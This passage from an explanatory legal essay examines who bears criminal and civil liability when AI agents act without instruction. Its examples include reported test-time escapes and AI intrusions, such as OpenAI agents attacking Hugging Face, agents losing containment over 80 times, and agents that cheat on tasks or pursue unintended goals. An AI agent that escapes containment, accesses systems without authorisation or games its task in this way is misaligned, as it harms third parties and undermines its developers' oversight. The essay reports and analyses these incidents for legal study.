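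Prosecutors might try to add together what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the bank's knowledge as the total of its employees' knowledge, after the bank failed to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been wary of this approach. Employees' intentions are also harder to add together than their knowledge. If one employee knows that agents have reached the internet and another knows that the next test involves hacking, together they know that the agents might attack real systems, but neither intends for them to break into a hospital's network.

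Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to loosen a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a documented analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. Prosecutors could also use the same document to convict a manager who read that containment was likely to fail and still approved the decision.

The law is much clearer about individuals who deliberately use agents to commit crimes. Someone who tells an agent to break into a hospital's computer network intends the access, and federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it themselves. An engineer who only built the model has no such intention. Section 1030 also does not make executives guilty merely because of their position.

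### Agents that act for a user

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on how the federal hacking law, the CFAA, applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case concerned Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, whose optional Assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site and sued in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026. The judge thought Amazon's refusal was decisive, even if its customers had let the Assistant into their accounts.

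The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside because it concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the customer's computer and communicates with Amazon from there. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, but those servers never contact Amazon.

Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* reports that the judges also read "whoever" in the statute to mean a person. They applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals.

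Amazon had relied on the court's own 2016 decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this decision lets a platform shut out a third party even if users have given that party their passwords. If the third party ignores a cease-and-desist letter, its further access is unauthorised. But the rule helps a platform only if the third party itself accessed the platform's computers.

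When an agent accesses a hospital's systems without being asked to, there is no customer who might be liable instead of the developer. The developer set the task, ran the model and controlled the machines that connected to the hospital. If an agent is "a tool, not a person", as the court said, then the company using it is the obvious party to treat as having accessed the system. The same reasoning makes intent harder to prove, because a tool has no intent and prosecutors must show that a person did.

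Lower courts should be cautious about extending the ruling. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided the question on the facts presented, and the case has gone back to the district court. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* reports that Judge John Hinderaker warned that applying a 1986 statute to AI agents could have unintended consequences. Amazon can still bring claims in contract and tort.

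### British and Australian offences

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has much the same weakness. Under section 1, the defendant must make a computer perform a function with intent to secure access, and must know that the access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers reckless impairment of a computer, and section 3ZA covers acts that cause or risk serious damage, such as loss of life or harm to national security. Under both of these sections, a person who causes an act to be done counts as doing it, which would help prosecutors if an AI agent carried out the act. But the defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised, and a company that believed its test network was sealed would not know this.

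Australia's Criminal Code also requires that a person intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised, although contributing substantially to the access counts as causing it. Australian prosecutors can also prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. This could matter in the Medicare case because the affected computers are in Australia. Prosecutors would still find it hard to establish an intention to enter a government portal from a careless testing culture.

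### What American authorities have done

Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, which also covers voluntary testing, directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the hacking law against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. An executive order can't change what prosecutors have to prove, however. Section 4's examples, such as employing AI agents to obtain data for a crime, fit criminals who use agents better than companies that lose control of them.

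FBI Director Kash Patel made a similar distinction when Senator Josh Hawley questioned him. He wanted to pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, the FBI would not pursue anyone over the 2026 testing accidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less definite, saying his department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who broke criminal law.

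In October Blanche set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate AI cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes its targets as foreign state actors, criminal organisations and fraudsters. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes. STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) says the guidance emphasises limits on what systems may do by themselves, continuous monitoring and independent testing. Having a poor programme is not itself a crime, but prosecutors may decline to charge a company because its programme is good.

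As of early December, no prosecutor appears to have announced charges over an intrusion that an AI developer's agent carried out without being asked. But Hawley opened a congressional investigation, and his subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September. That day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without proving that anyone intended a break-in. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, as saying that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

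California avoided the problem of intent in the same way when it sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls on its tests but ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

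California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each customer whom a false promise misled, the total could be enormous. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost the company more than either penalty. Civil penalties go to public bodies, not to victims such as Hugging Face.

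### Suing for negligence

Victims can seek compensation by suing for negligence, which does not require intent. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises.

American judges often think about reasonable precautions in the way Judge Learned Hand did in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that better isolation for a test network would cost $2 million, and that without it there is a 5% chance of an escape causing $100 million of harm:

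5% × $100 million = $5 million

The expected harm is more than the cost, so a reasonable company would pay for the isolation if it removed the whole risk. If the isolation only cut the chance of harm from 5% to 4%, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, which is less than its $2 million cost. It breaks even if it cuts the chance by two percentage points.

The risk also grows with the number of tests. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious escape, 50 independent tests have a combined chance of almost 5%. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents therefore cannot judge its precautions by the risk from a single agent.

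Publicised incidents change this calculation, just as they weaken a state's claim that it could not have foreseen an attack. Suppose that early in 2026 a careful engineer would have estimated a 1% chance of escape. The expected harm was $1 million, so leaving out the isolation was defensible. After OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed intrusions by their models, the same engineer might estimate a 5% chance, which raises the expected harm to $5 million. A company that still left out the isolation would probably be negligent.

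OpenAI's reply to California could therefore count against the company, because if every major laboratory has the problem, each can foresee it. A company also cannot excuse its carelessness by showing that its competitors are equally careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for failing to carry radios that would have picked up storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

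Negligence would still be hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, points out that testing a model with reduced safeguards has real benefits, so it isn't obvious that OpenAI was unreasonable to do so. A victim would have to say what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model, when developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned. The developer also holds much of the evidence.

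American courts also often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss. A company that paid investigators and replaced its credentials might recover nothing, while a patient who was hurt when hospital equipment failed would have a stronger claim.

The hacking law partly covers this gap by letting victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. But they must prove a violation, which raises the problem of intent again, and the law bars claims for negligent software design.

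### Product, strict and employer's liability

Senator Hawley wants to treat agents as products. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that he told the hearing that "if you make a faulty product and it causes people harm", the makers have to pay. Product liability may offer less than he suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998 an influential guide for American judges has called for weighing a design's risks against its benefits, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. Product liability is a particularly poor fit for a research model that the developer never sold, because it falls on those who sell or distribute the product.

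Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply it to keeping wild animals and to a few activities that remain very dangerous despite care, such as blasting. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compares a developer to a tiger owner who put no lock on the cage, although leaving the cage unlocked would also be negligent. Weil would extend strict liability to frontier AI companies. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to do this under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The rule for dangerous activities also applies to physical harm, which most intrusions do not cause.

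An employer must normally pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and trained them carefully. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable. The rule does not apply to an AI system, which is not an employee or a legal person. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses two ways to close this gap. Lawmakers could adopt the duties that *Law-Following AI* proposes for AI agents, or courts could ask whether an agent's act would have been unlawful if a human had done it.

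Either change might let a company escape liability in the most worrying cases. Weil gives the example of a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if he breaks a customer's arm at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. An agent that cheats to complete its task resembles the bouncer at the door. An agent that pursues a goal its developer never intended looks more like the bouncer who left his post, so the developer could argue that the agent was acting for its own purposes. Lawmakers who adopted the employment rule would need to exclude that argument.

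California already bars a related defence. Since January 2026, under its law AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not give plaintiffs a new claim. Srinivasan (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems*, adds that it does not settle how to divide blame when one company's agent chooses another company's agent, which then calls a third. No human picked that combination, and possibly no company has records of the whole chain.

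Contracts can shift the cost of an AI agent's mistakes between a developer and its customer. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's terms, which make business customers "solely responsible" for mistakes its AI makes. Such a term does not bind a third party whose computers the agent damages. The third party can sue both companies, which may then dispute who pays.

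Different rules apply when the agent works for a government. Section 1030 exempts lawfully authorised activities of American law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and immunity rules block many lawsuits against the state. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter door, the Supreme Court also shielded military suppliers from design claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about. A general-purpose model may not meet that test, because no specification covers most of what it can do or how updates will change it.

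### The EU's Product Liability Directive

European consumers will have an easier route under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied non-commercially, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable if that product is defective.

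Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to learn or gain new features after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, an update, a missing safety update, a substantial modification or something the system learned, provided the cause was within the manufacturer's control. The directive therefore deals with adaptation more directly than most of the security rules do.

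Suppose a company sells an AI heating controller in 2027, and an update six months later makes it shut down during a frost. A pipe bursts, ruining a family's furniture and destroying the photographs on their computer. The family can claim for both, but the bakery downstairs, which has the same controller, cannot claim for its damaged ovens or lost sales. Only individuals can claim as victims, and only for death, injury, property damage and data loss. The directive excludes property used exclusively for business and data used for professional purposes.

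Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. They can also ease the claimant's burden of proof when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. Unless national law excludes this defence, a manufacturer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Published incident reports add to that knowledge, so they weaken this defence as well.

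The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never marketed. Companies and governments in Europe must still rely on each country's negligence law or their contracts. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

### Whether existing law is enough

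Those who favour relying on existing law point out that it already reaches companies. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued AI providers, argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much to hold companies liable while Congress is deadlocked. Calo adds that negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. California sued OpenAI under existing law. As the technology changes, judges can also adapt general standards such as reasonable care, whereas a detailed AI law might be out of date within a year.

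Critics reply that the remaining gaps in liability favour the companies with the most control. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees important gaps, especially for model developers. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act.

Existing law works against people who use agents to commit crimes, and it probably works against a company that ignores a clear warning and injures someone. It is weakest when an internal test harms strangers financially, because hacking law requires intent, product law usually requires a sale, and negligence law may not cover the loss. Such accidents happened several times in 2026, so the critics have the better case on this point.

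### Proposals for reform

**Strict liability** would spare victims from proving what a careful laboratory would have done. Suppose the $2 million isolation cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. A company that installs it is not negligent, so under current law the victims bear the remaining expected loss of $1 million. Under strict liability the company bears that loss, so it has a reason both to make dangerous tests safer and to run fewer of them.

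The main objection is that companies might cut back on useful safety tests too. And a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Speakers on the panel Keith reported on discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which created an insurance scheme for American nuclear power. Insurers would struggle to price such policies at first because they have few past cases.

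The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, is meant to create a new recklessness offence. It was still pending in November. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for* says the bill would cover operators who knowingly run "an AI agent that recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. If the final text makes recklessness a property of the agent, courts will have to decide what it means for software to disregard a risk. It would be better to require recklessness in the person who runs the agent, as Hawley himself proposed in a newspaper article, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

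Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, which is a reasonable basis for compensation but a harsh one for sending executives to prison, as Murphy says could happen.

Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes an offence based on British laws that punish companies for failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion or fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove the harm and its connection to the company's systems, but not that the AI's conduct met the definition of another crime. Under the British laws, companies can defend themselves by showing that they had reasonable procedures. Such an offence suits intrusions that nobody ordered well, because a court can fine the company for its own failure without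 deciding what an AI agent intended.

Other bills are narrower or less developed. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act deals with agents that serve consumers.

**Duties to supervise and log** would help under any of these rules. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that trace how agents from different companies interact, so that courts don't have to improvise. The duty needs a penalty, or a company with something to hide will keep poor records. Lawmakers could borrow the European approach to undisclosed evidence and let courts presume fault if logs are missing. Secure storage costs would be harder for smaller developers to bear, so the duty should depend on what an agent can do and what it can access.

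**Safe harbours** protect companies from liability if they meet a set standard. They give a developer a clear target and a reason to spend money on safety before an accident. But a standard written for one generation of models may be inadequate for the next, and a company that met it would have little reason to do more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the laboratories are asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposes.

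The case for protecting companies that disclose promptly is stronger. California built part of its complaint on OpenAI's own reports, so other laboratories may decide to publish less. Lawmakers could reduce the penalties for a company that reports an intrusion within days and preserves the evidence, while still letting victims recover their losses in full.
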